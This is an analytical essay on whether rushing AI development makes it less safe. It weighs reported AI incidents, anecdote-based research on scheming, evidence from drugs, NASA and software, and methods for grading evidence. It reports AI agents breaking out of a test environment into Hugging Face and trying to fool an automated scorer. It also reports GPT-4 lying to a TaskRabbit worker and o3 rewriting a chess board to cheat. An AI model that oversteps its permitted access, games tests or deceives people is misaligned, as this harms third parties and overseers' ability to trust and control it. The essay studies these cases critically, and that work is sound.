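OpenAI's agents were back on the internet by July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. The company did not find out until a week later, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response. But hindsight makes such signals look clearer than they were, and OpenAI doesn't say how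 many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

The evidence here is also consistent with haste as a cause, but again doesn't prove it. OpenAI's account of the decisions on June 27 and July 7 mentions no deadline or competitor. Restarting the tests two days after discovering a takeover looks hurried, but staff who believed they had fixed the problem might have done the same without time pressure. Mark Chen's memo that month about shorter release cycles is evidence that the company was moving fast, but it doesn't link that pace to either decision. The model responsible for most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so a launch date for that model can't have been the reason.

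The incident happened during a safety test, so it also doesn't fit the usual complaint that companies test too little. OpenAI ran the test without some of its safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and skipping it would have prevented the attack. OpenAI lacked adequate containment and monitoring. It says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company is making this claim about itself in hindsight, but the claim identifies a specific missing safeguard. It isn't documented whether OpenAI lacked that safeguard because it was rushing, saving money or failing to foresee the need.

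The best-documented contributing cause is that many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Impossibility may not explain all of this difference, because agents may also work longer on unsolved tasks, and OpenAI found that longer work made them more likely to join the board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for going out of bounds, and that this behaviour had become more common during one training run.

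OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. Attributing this difficulty to haste would be an inference, although a slower company could check more tasks.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent at OpenAI. They agreed with the company on seven questions to investigate, including the agents' instructions, reasoning and attempts at concealment. None of the questions was about schedules or competition, and the effectiveness of the safeguards was out of scope. The report doesn't mention haste, but given these limits, the omission is not evidence either way.

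OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that, except where they noted it, the company removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their editing decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called the terms extremely restrictive and suggested that the law should force companies to accept neutral investigators after serious incidents. OpenAI's own review of how it handled the warnings, which was still under way when it published its technical report, is the most likely place for a documented link to haste.

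| What the haste story predicts | GPT-4o update | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| A missing check or a warning that staff overrode | Documented | Documented |
| Pressure to move quickly | Inferred from reports about another model | Inferred from the quick restart and a memo about release cycles |
| A deadline or rival given as the reason at the time | Nothing published | Nothing published |
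| More time would have prevented the harm | Doubtful, because the existing tests looked good | Plausible if OpenAI had kept the tests switched off while it investigated |

### How a story changes in retelling

Even showing that something is possible requires an accurate account of what happened. Early reports of the Hugging Face attack, such as one by Fortune (2026) in July, described agents searching for the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's report, published the same day, still describes them as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues had read far more than most journalists could, but they left much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that these agents made mistakes.

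The companies also revised their own accounts. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that one edit replaced a statement about answer keys with a weaker one about apparent connections. Dubach sensibly defends such corrections if they are dated, because readers can then see what each company knew and when. However, people who remember only the July version will miss the corrections.

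Retellings of a well-known story about GPT-4 usually leave out a researcher's role in it. In the usual version, the model hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. It then lied to the worker by claiming to be blind. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and used the site on the model's behalf, because the model couldn't browse the web. The prompts and transcript aren't public, so outsiders can't check whether the researcher also hinted that the model should lie.

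The full version still supports the limited claim that GPT-4 could produce a plausible lie during a task. It doesn't support the more alarming claim that made the story famous, that GPT-4 came up with the plan and carried it out alone.

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers recorded the most impressive examples without working out how many would occur by chance. If one random pair of signs in 200 suited the occasion, a chimpanzee that made 2,000 pairs would produce about ten that seemed inspired.

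The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to show that his chimpanzee, Nim, could use language. But he documented every interaction between Nim and the trainers and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and repeatedly demanded an orange. After Terrace published his results, funding for the field collapsed.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in studies of scheming. Many rely on striking examples, lack control groups, don't define what would count as scheming, or describe models in terms that assume human intentions. Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers accompany any anecdote with how often the behaviour occurred and under what conditions. They also recommend that researchers compare cases that differ in only one respect, state in advance which theory they are testing, and avoid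 words such as "pretending" unless the experiment justifies them.

A count doesn't help if the definition behind it is too broad. In one study of AI models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 percent of games, which is clearly cheating. But the study's definition of hacking also included unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. A model that played badly could therefore be counted as hacking.

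### Single cases as early warnings

Defenders of anecdotes reply that people can take a warning seriously without knowing how often the behavior occurs. If a model deceives its supervisors once, people know that it can, and waiting for a careful study of a dangerous ability could mean waiting too long. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post by one of the outside investigators on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

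Summerfield and colleagues agree that anecdotes can draw attention to worst cases, and that a study with every possible control might appear too late to matter when models change every few months. But they say researchers have put too much weight on speed. They give the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out. The player could be cheating or mistaken, and only a pattern of calls would show which. They also warn against using high stakes to justify a lower standard of evidence. High stakes are a reason to take precautions even when harm is less likely, but they don't make the harm more likely.

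A single incident can be a good reason to run an experiment, but it is a poor substitute for one. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how often models try to break into surrounding systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by more than 99% when the models ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in Codex, its coding product. The incident alone could not have shown this. The result means that the danger depends heavily on how a company runs the model, and that an attack by agents in a research environment is a poor guide to what customers will see.

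The Hugging Face record is also much better evidence than the TaskRabbit story. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. The agents' instructions allowed them to use only one specified weakness, so they weren't simply following instructions. One remaining alternative explanation is that agents treated requests they received from other agents on the board as instructions.

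About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. They shared plans and gave each other assignments, so the attack is one event rather than about 700 independent cases of misbehaviour.

### Collections of anecdotes

A large collection of anecdotes might seem like stronger evidence than a single one. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 stories of AI systems that surprised their creators, drawn from the work of more than 100 researchers. Some are successes, such as a move by AlphaGo that Go experts at first took for a mistake. In others, a system scored well without doing what its designers wanted.

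The collection avoids some of the faults that Summerfield and colleagues describe. Researchers provided new first-hand accounts for 16 of the stories, and Dharna and colleagues sometimes contacted the people behind the rest to clarify details. This reduces errors from retelling, though it can't prevent people from misremembering events from ten years ago. Dharna and colleagues also left out most staged demonstrations, in which testers set up a situation to see whether a model would misbehave. Most of the surprises occurred while people were trying to do something else, so it is harder to argue that the researchers provoked them.

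The stories come from many kinds of AI research, which is good evidence that such surprises aren't limited to one method. But Dharna and colleagues also conclude that the tendency towards unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI", and 26 selected stories aren't enough to establish that. Suppose researchers have run 100,000 projects. There would be 100 stories to choose from if one project in 1,000 produced a story worth telling, and 10,000 if one in ten did. The best 26 could look the same in either case.

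Dharna and colleagues have opened a public repository and invited readers to contribute, but even a thousand entries wouldn't show how common surprises are. People with a surprise to report are much more likely to respond than people whose systems behaved as expected.

The collection also wasn't designed to show whether haste makes such failures more likely. To study that, researchers could randomly sample projects from a list made before anyone knew the results, then ask every team whether its system had done anything unexpected and whether the team had cut planned checks to meet a deadline. With 100 projects that had cut checks and 100 that hadn't, they would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the rate of unexpected behavior from 10 to 25 percent.

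## Evidence from other industries

AI companies publish too little about their testing to show whether rushing makes their models less safe, so people debating the pace of AI development cite cases from older industries. Some of these industries have good records of how fast they worked and what failed. But even a well-documented case can be a poor guide to AI, and people tend to remember the cases that ended dramatically.

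### The analogies of the pacing debate

Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* uses the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of haste and the 1975 Asilomar conference as an example of restraint. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and the article says that pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the plane's limitations. At Asilomar, in California, biologists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different species. The article says that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do.

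One case of each can't show how often rivals hold back. The MAX comes to mind because it crashed, so using it as an example is selecting on the outcome. Airbus was in the same race, and its competing plane, the A320neo, has had no comparable disaster. The danger may have come from being behind, or Boeing may have managed its project badly, but two companies are too few to tell. Process tracing would also require evidence about Boeing's motives, and the article cites none.

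AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, from the same month, quotes Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, using aviation to argue the other side. He suggested judging AI companies as people judge airlines, by whether they are on time and haven't crashed. Airlines also compete hard, and their record suggests an industry can be both punctual and very safe after decades of regulation and accident investigation.

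Asilomar has the opposite selection problem, because people remember it as a success. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, asks whether AI leaders could follow the biologists' example and slow down together. In a less encouraging case from the same field, a 2015 international summit on gene editing said it would be irresponsible to make gene-edited babies before scientists had resolved the safety questions. Three years later, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had made gene-edited babies.

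Asilomar is good evidence that competing scientists can agree to pause, but much weaker evidence that their pause prevented any harm. Recombinant DNA research might have been safe without it, and no group continued the research at full speed for comparison.

Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) makes the stronger claim that biotechnology companies settled in Cambridge, Massachusetts, precisely because its rules were clear. In 1976, the city had a board of ordinary residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer, decide whether Harvard could build a recombinant DNA laboratory. The board allowed it, with safeguards much like those from Asilomar, and the companies came later. But Cambridge also had Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which would have attracted such companies under many sets of rules. Testing the claim would require comparing cities that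 had similar universities and different rules.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Drug regulators record when they approve each product and any problems that follow. Until 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limits for reviewing new drugs. A law passed that year let it collect fees from drug companies in exchange for faster reviews. By 2008, it was promising to decide on 90 percent of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

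Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) examined whether drugs approved just before a deadline were less safe than drugs approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe problem if it later received a "black box" warning about serious risks or left the market for safety reasons. They found such problems in 14 percent of the drugs approved just before a deadline and 3 percent of the others, an odds ratio of about 5.

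The FDA pointed out mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted that the study had omitted four or five black-box warnings, but said that the FDA's own records had missed "a whole bunch". KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15 percent of 88 drugs near a deadline and 5 percent of 226 others. The odds ratio falls to about 3.4, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 7.9.

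Those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a dispute over a few warnings could change the result. If the researchers had wrongly counted four of the 13, the odds ratio would be about 2.2, and its interval would include 1, the value that indicates no difference.

A larger follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), begins by showing that the deadlines clearly affected when the FDA made its decisions. For priority drugs still under review, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. There was no such peak before the law.

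The researchers then compared 337 drugs, adjusting for the year of submission, the disease, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that reviewers cut short their final discussions of a drug's label and risk management as a deadline approaches.

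Another possible explanation is that some drugs raise difficult questions. These drugs take longer to review, so they are more likely to still be under review as the deadline approaches, and they may also be more dangerous however long the review lasts. The best check would be to compare drugs approved just before a deadline with those approved just after it. The later drugs should have fewer problems if haste explains the result, and at least as many if the difficulty of the drugs explains it.

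Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had criticised the 2008 study, also co-wrote a reply to the follow-up. *Time Enough for Safety*, which he wrote with Schick and Lanthier, reports that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant after they corrected errors and added plausible confounders. The FDA had an interest in that result, but the reanalysis still shows that the original finding depends on disputed choices. It doesn't show that deadlines are harmless, because a real effect can easily fail to reach significance when so few drugs have severe problems.

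Evidence from other countries supports the idea that haste affects safety. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) studied informal deadlines, such as the end of the year, in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.6 percent of drug approvals, more than twice the share expected if approvals were spread evenly. Drugs approved just before informal deadlines had more adverse effects, including deaths, and the link was strongest for the drugs that regulators had rushed most. These deadlines are unrelated to a drug's chemistry, so they provide a better natural experiment than the FDA's review clock, although regulators may still leave their hardest cases until the end of the year.

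None of these studies counts the people who would have died waiting for a slower review. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a newsletter post against requiring government approval for AI models, points to deaths from FDA delays. The agency approved the heart drug propranolol three years after it became available in Europe, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. The post says experts estimate that delays to propranolol and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that deadlines could be beneficial on balance, so even proof that deadlines reduce safety wouldn't settle how fast a regulator should work.

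### NASA's "faster, better, cheaper" missions

In 1992, NASA's new head, Daniel Goldin, told the agency to fly more missions with smaller budgets and shorter schedules. Ward (2010), in *Faster, Better, Cheaper Revisited*, counts sixteen such missions by the end of 1999, using a history by Howard McCurdy. Nine of the first ten succeeded, including Mars Pathfinder, which landed a rover for one-fifteenth of what the Viking missions to Mars had cost. Then four of the five missions in 1999 failed.

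The success rate therefore depends on when one stops counting, and on what one counts.

| Missions counted | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The first ten under the new approach | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| All sixteen, to the end of 1999 | 10 of 16 | 63% |
| Those of 1999 alone | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Every NASA payload over eight years | 136 of 146 | 93% |

The last row comes from Goldin's 2000 Senate testimony, as reported in Government Executive's *Faster and Cheaper, but Not Better* (2000). His count includes many payloads from outside the sixteen-mission programme. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nasa's Course Correction* adds that the ten failures made up under 3 percent of total costs. According to Spaceflight Now, a NASA review team also called the overall success rate "impressively high", but put the rate at about two in three for missions that pushed the new approach to its limits.

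Ten missions were too few to establish a 90 percent success rate, although a reviewer in 1997 would have had reason to call the programme a triumph. The confidence interval for that rate runs from about 56 to nearly 100 percent, which includes the final rate of 63 percent. Even so, bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the later failures. If the six failures had fallen at random among the sixteen missions, the chance of no more than one among the first ten would be less than 1 percent. That calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, because people chose where to divide the record after seeing the failures.

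Tony Spear, who had managed Pathfinder, investigated for NASA what had changed. His *NASA FBC Task Final Report* says that the early missions had goals that fitted their budgets and schedules, while some later ones had harder goals and tighter limits. He blames most failures on poor communication and on mistakes in engineering and management, and recommends that NASA "slow down some". But he rejects the saying that a project can be only two of faster, better and cheaper, and reports that none of the hundreds of people he interviewed wanted to go back to the old way of working.

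McCurdy's conclusions, which Ward quotes, suggest that the early teams saved money and time mainly by giving up capability rather than safety. Engineers could cut cost and time without much loss of reliability if they accepted "modest reductions in spacecraft capability". Projects went wrong when managers cut the schedule faster than they simplified the spacecraft. A study that compared only speed and reliability would have missed the loss of capability.

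Ward argues that ten successes refute the claim that speed, quality and low cost can't go together. The successes show that the combination is possible, but not that it is usually wise. He also proposes judging the programme by success per dollar. All sixteen missions together cost less than the Cassini mission to Saturn, so by that standard the programme did well even with six failures.

An independent review of the Mars missions, published by NASA, called the approach effective if "properly applied". But if people decide whether managers applied it properly only after seeing whether a mission failed, no failure can count against the approach. NASA could have avoided this problem by defining proper application in advance, for instance as a minimum amount of testing for a spacecraft of a given complexity.

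### Software teams that are both fast and stable

DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys people who work in software about how often their teams release updates and how often those updates cause failures. For years it has found that faster teams also tend to have more stable software. In its 2024 report, the fastest group of teams said that about 5 percent of their updates caused failures, compared with 40 percent for the slowest.

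Good management can make faster teams appear more stable in a survey even if speed makes every team less stable. Suppose 4 percent of a well-run team's updates fail when it releases them weekly, and 6 percent when it releases them daily. For a badly run team, 20 percent fail with monthly releases and 25 percent with weekly ones. If the well-run team releases daily and the badly run team monthly, the faster team will appear much more stable in a survey, even though releasing more often raises both teams' failure rates.

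Speed may also help directly. A team that releases every day makes smaller changes, so its engineers can find and undo mistakes more easily. But releasing often is different from rushing. A team with thorough automated tests can release many times a day without skipping tests, while a team that releases twice a year may rush before each deadline.

Faster teams aren't always more stable, either. In the 2024 survey, the second-fastest group reported that 20 percent of its updates failed, twice the rate of the next slower group. And a low failure rate per update can still mean more failures in total. A team with 30 updates a month and a 5 percent failure rate has 1.5 failures a month on average, while a team with one update and a 40 percent failure rate has 0.4. The rate may be the better measure for small faults that engineers can quickly fix, but the total matters more for a rare disaster.

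AI coding tools allow a partial test, because they speed up coding without necessarily improving a team's testing or management. DORA's 2024 report estimated that a 25 percent increase in a team's use of AI was associated with a 1.5 percent fall in delivery speed and a 7.2 percent fall in stability. In its 2025 report, greater use of AI was associated with faster delivery but still with lower stability. Teams that adopt AI may differ from others in many ways, so these results don't prove that AI caused the changes. They do suggest that delivery can become faster but less stable when the speed comes from a new tool rather than from better practices.

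### A test for transferring a finding to AI

Before applying a result from one of these industries to AI, one should check four things. Whatever linked speed to safety in that industry should also operate in AI development. The people involved should have comparable incentives and a similar ability to detect and reverse errors. The worst possible outcomes should also be similar, because a failure rate that is acceptable for a space probe may be intolerable elsewhere.

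| Case | Same mechanism | Comparable incentives | Detecting and reversing errors | Comparable worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Plausible: a company behind its rival hides a product's limits | Largely: commercial rivalry | Authorities grounded the planes, but only after a second crash | No: hundreds of deaths |
| Asilomar | Yes, for a joint pause | No: far less money at stake | Uncertain: an escaped organism might be impossible to recall | Perhaps: scientists feared a spreading disease |
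| Drug deadlines | Yes, for a review cut short | Partly: a regulator protecting its funding | Partly: regulators can withdraw a drug, but harm may take years to appear | Only for ordinary product harms |
| NASA's missions | Partly: harder goals on tighter schedules | Partly: pressure on budgets, but no race for customers | Failures are obvious, though usually too late to save the spacecraft | No: mostly lost money and data |
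| DORA's software teams | Yes for routine updates, doubtful for training powerful models | Often: many teams work for competing companies | Much easier: engineers can often undo an update within hours | No: usually an interruption of service |

The drug studies are the most relevant to AI, but they apply more closely to a government body that reviews models than to a company that tests its own. If lawmakers gave such a body a strict deadline and tied its funding to meeting it, the body would be in much the same situation as the FDA. A company that cuts its tests short to beat a rival is rushing for a different reason and could respond differently to the same deadline.

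NASA's record is a poor guide to catastrophic risks, mainly because it is measured in success per dollar. That measure makes sense when a failure costs only money and engineers can learn from it before the next mission. Ward concedes that thousands of failures would be unattractive on missions with astronauts aboard. A more useful finding is that teams got into trouble when they cut schedules without simplifying their designs, since this concerns how failures arise rather than how many are tolerable.

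DORA's results apply fairly well to ordinary chatbot updates, which a company can reverse quickly. OpenAI, for example, began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. The results apply poorly when a company can't undo the harm or doesn't notice it. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies.

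The Asilomar comparison is weakest on incentives. El Español's *Moratorias a la ciencia* (2026) observes that scientists raised the alarm in the 1970s, whereas the heads of large technology companies are raising it now. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* attributes a more recent pause, in research on "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules), to five conditions: scientists agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money had gone into the work, the field was small, no government had staked its position on winning, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own projects. One success can't show that all five were necessary. But a pause among AI companies would have to work without at least two of them, because AI has attracted enormous investment and governments want to win.

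A joint pause also requires participants to detect cheating. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the 1963 nuclear test ban covered atmospheric tests, which other countries could detect from a distance, but not underground tests, which they couldn't. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks just like one answering customers' questions. Arms control is therefore a better precedent for limits that outsiders can check, such as a cap on the number of chips in a building, than for a limit on how fast AI improves itself.

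## Rating the whole body of evidence and deciding when it is enough

No single study is likely to settle how much safety AI developers give up when they hurry, so decision-makers have to combine mathematical models, experiments, company records and cases from other industries, all of which have weaknesses. Medicine has formal methods for rating a similar mix of evidence on whether a treatment works. But a rating doesn't determine what to do, because some decisions need much stronger evidence than others.

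### How medicine grades evidence

Many medical reviewers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. *The efficacy of acupuncture on endometrial receptivity in infertile women*, a review that uses GRADE, defines high certainty as being very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. Another review, *Acute and chronic effects of stretching on balance*, defines low certainty as meaning that further research is very likely to change the estimate.

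*ENGINE*, a project on medical guidelines, explains that reviewers rate the certainty of evidence separately for each outcome. The same trials might give high certainty that a drug lowers blood pressure but low certainty that it prevents deaths, because few patients died.

Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies starts with a low one. Reviewers then look for five problems that can lower the rating. *Smaller hamstrings autograft size after primary ACL reconstruction*, a review of knee surgery, uses a points system in which trials start with 4 points and observational studies with 2, and each problem can take off one or two.

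| Reason to lower the rating | What reviewers look for | Example from research on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies | Inventors of a training method choose the rival method they compare it with |
| Inconsistency | Results that differ for no known reason | Apparently the same safety training cost a model 43 points on a maths test in one paper and 18 in another |
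| Indirectness | People, treatments or outcomes unlike those that matter | Online volunteers stand in for AI companies |
| Imprecision | Few cases or a wide confidence interval | A correlation across seven models fits a nearly perfect trade-off or none |
| Unpublished results | Signs that unwelcome findings are missing | Companies choose which testing periods to disclose |

A rating can be raised if the effect is very large, if there is a dose-response gradient, or if confounding would have hidden the effect. In a dose-response gradient, more of the cause goes with more of the effect, as when the drugs that regulators had rushed most before informal deadlines caused the most harm. As an example of confounding, developers probably test dangerous models for longer, which makes long testing look harmful. If a study still found fewer problems after longer testing, the true benefit would probably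 be larger than it appeared.

For example, the FDA deadline studies start at 2 because they are observational. Drugs approved just before a deadline had about seven times the odds of a safety withdrawal, so a reviewer might add a point. But the reviewer would take off one point for inconsistency, because a reanalysis found that the link wasn't robust, and another for imprecision, because few drugs had severe problems. That leaves 1, or very low. A reviewer who also counted the gradient from the study of informal deadlines might give a 2. Reviewers using GRADE can still disagree like this, but they have to say exactly where they disagree.

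### Combining studies with different errors

*Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) describes triangulation as combining results from several approaches whose main sources of bias are unrelated. If the results agree, the conclusion is stronger, because for it to be wrong, a separate error would have had to produce each result.

Suppose competition has no effect on safety, but bias gives each of three studies a 30 percent chance of finding one. If the biases are unrelated, the chance that all three studies find an effect is 2.7 percent. If the studies share a single bias, that chance could be as high as 30 percent, in which case the second and third studies would add no evidence.

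Agreement between sources is especially convincing when their biases should push the results in opposite directions. Testers who complain to journalists may exaggerate how far testing times have fallen, while companies that publish their own figures may understate it. If both sources showed a fall, neither bias could explain it. But they partly disagree, because the published periods show no steady decline. Lawlor and colleagues say that when results conflict, the known biases help to identify what research is needed next. Here, the research needed is a count of testing hours for every release, including those for which companies have disclosed nothing.

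Studies that look independent can share an error. The language models that played the AI race game faced the same rules as the human players, so a flaw in the game would affect both sets of results. Gan's papers on takeoff all rely on the same few numbers from the AI Futures Project. Counting these studies as independent would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

Researchers can avoid this by choosing complementary approaches in advance, as *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends. The approaches can differ in their methods, the people they sample or what they measure. In AI, a laboratory could train a model with and without a safety method while a government institute attacked both versions and an academic group measured how useful people found them. So far, researchers have made most comparisons between kinds of evidence on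 AI trade-offs afterwards, using whatever studies already existed.

### Where these methods fit AI badly

An AI model may have a successor within months, whereas a drug prescribed today is chemically the same as the one tested in a trial ten years ago. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A careful review that takes a year to write may therefore describe models that few people still use.

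In GRADE's terms, evidence about AI becomes more indirect as it ages. For example, the link among older models between capability and misaligned acts such as blackmail didn't appear among newer ones, although the difference may be due to chance. A sensible rating would list the models it covers and expire after a set time unless someone renewed it.

The other difficulty is that laboratories hold much of the data. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal tests, but publish only some of this. They also have internal systems more capable than any the public can use. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a figure that has been growing about 3.5-fold a year.

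Medical reviewers check for missing studies by plotting each study's result against its precision. If small studies with disappointing results were not published, the plot is lopsided. This method needs many studies of the same question, so it can't reveal an unknown number of unpublished tests inside a few companies.

Even published test scores may measure the wrong outcome. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories. Their benchmark scores hardly changed, so a reviewer who used benchmarks to rate the safety of this training would have missed the harm.

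AI research also has no agreed rule for what to admit as evidence. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, points out that the International AI Safety Report doesn't require its sources to have passed peer review. The report's writers judge sources by their originality, impact and openness about methods. This is reasonable because peer review can take longer than a model stays current, but it leaves readers dependent on the writers' judgement. Publishing a grade for each main claim would let readers check that judgement.

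### An audit of one claim

In a passage headed "Competition intensifies speed-versus-safety trade-offs", the safety report by Bengio and colleagues says that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind faster rivals, that delaying a release for more testing risks losing market share, and that countries may face similar trade-offs. The passage cites eight references.

Four of the eight are theoretical. *Racing to the Precipice* and *To regulate or not* present models of AI races. Judging by their titles and where they were published, the other two are a research agenda for modelling an AI "bidding war" (2019) and a study of AI races between unequal competitors (2022).

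On the same basis, three more appear to be expert argument, which counts here as opinion: *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) and *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). The eighth, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), is a literature review with an analysis of incentives. It is the only one likely to contain data about companies, but a review of what they publish can't show whether competition made them less careful. None of the eight appears to be a case study.

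The references are also less independent than their number suggests. Luís Moniz Pereira, Tom Lenaerts and The Anh Han co-wrote three of the four theoretical works, and Han later helped run the online race experiment. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the safety report, is also the first author of *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*.

Some of the references give weak support to the statements that cite them. The statement about countries cites *Racing to the Precipice*, but the teams in that paper could be any groups, and the paper assumes the trade-off. The statement about market share cites a model and an argument, although market share can be measured. All eight works predate the 2025 reports of shortened testing at OpenAI, which at least concern real releases.

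GRADE has no starting level for theory or opinion, so the heading's claim can't be graded on these references alone. It has more support when the other evidence on competition and haste is included. Suppose the outcome of interest is how much safety testing AI companies do.

- The 45 experimental designs on competition and moral behaviour were randomised, so they start at 4. They lose one point because their results vary so much, and two because volunteers who cheat or give to charity are a long way from companies that test models. That leaves 1.
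- The published testing periods are observational and start at 2. They lose a point because companies choose what to disclose, and another because testers' accounts point the other way.
- The drug studies also start at 2, and lose at least a point because a regulator with a deadline differs from a company with a rival.

The rating is very low. Triangulation supports slightly more confidence, because the moral-behaviour experiments and the drug studies both point towards harm and are unlikely to share a bias. The claim could still be true, since a very low rating means only that a good new study could easily change the answer.

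The text under the heading is more careful and better supported than the heading itself, because it says only that firms "may" face a disadvantage. OpenAI's clause about relaxing its safeguards and Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause are direct evidence that leading companies think a disadvantage is possible. The safety report would have been more persuasive if it had cited OpenAI's clause and hedged its heading in the same way.

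### How much evidence a decision needs

People regularly act on weak evidence, and they are often right to. A parent who has read one doubtful report about a toy may take it away from a child, because little is lost by doing so. A simple rule is that acting is justified when the probability of harm, multiplied by the loss that acting would avoid, is greater than the loss that acting would cause.

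Suppose a safety measure costs $2 billion and would prevent a $50 billion loss if a certain danger is real. The measure is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 2/50, or 4 percent. At 10 percent, the expected avoidable loss is $5 billion, so the measure is worth taking even though the danger probably isn't real.

A measure is worth its cost only if it prevents enough of the loss. If this one would prevent only a fifth of the damage, it would avoid $10 billion, and its expected benefit of $1 billion would be less than its cost. Evidence that a measure works therefore matters as much as evidence that the danger exists, although the public argument is mostly about the danger.

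The rule also shows when a disagreement doesn't matter. Someone who thinks the probability is 10 percent and someone who thinks it is 75 percent should both accept a measure with a threshold of 4 percent. They would disagree about a measure with a threshold of 20 percent, and paying for research to find out who is right would be worthwhile only in that case.

Besides acting now or never, a third option is to wait for better evidence. Suppose the probability of danger is 10 percent and a one-year study would show for certain whether the danger is real. If the danger is real, the $50 billion loss may occur before the study ends, and it would be irreversible. If the loss hasn't occurred by then, the $2 billion measure will prevent it. A temporary measure costing $0.5 billion would prevent the loss during the study.

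| Choice | Expected total if a real danger has a 10% chance of striking during the study | Expected total if that chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Adopt the permanent measure now | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Wait for the study, then decide | $0.68 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Adopt the temporary measure, then decide | $0.7 billion | $0.7 billion |

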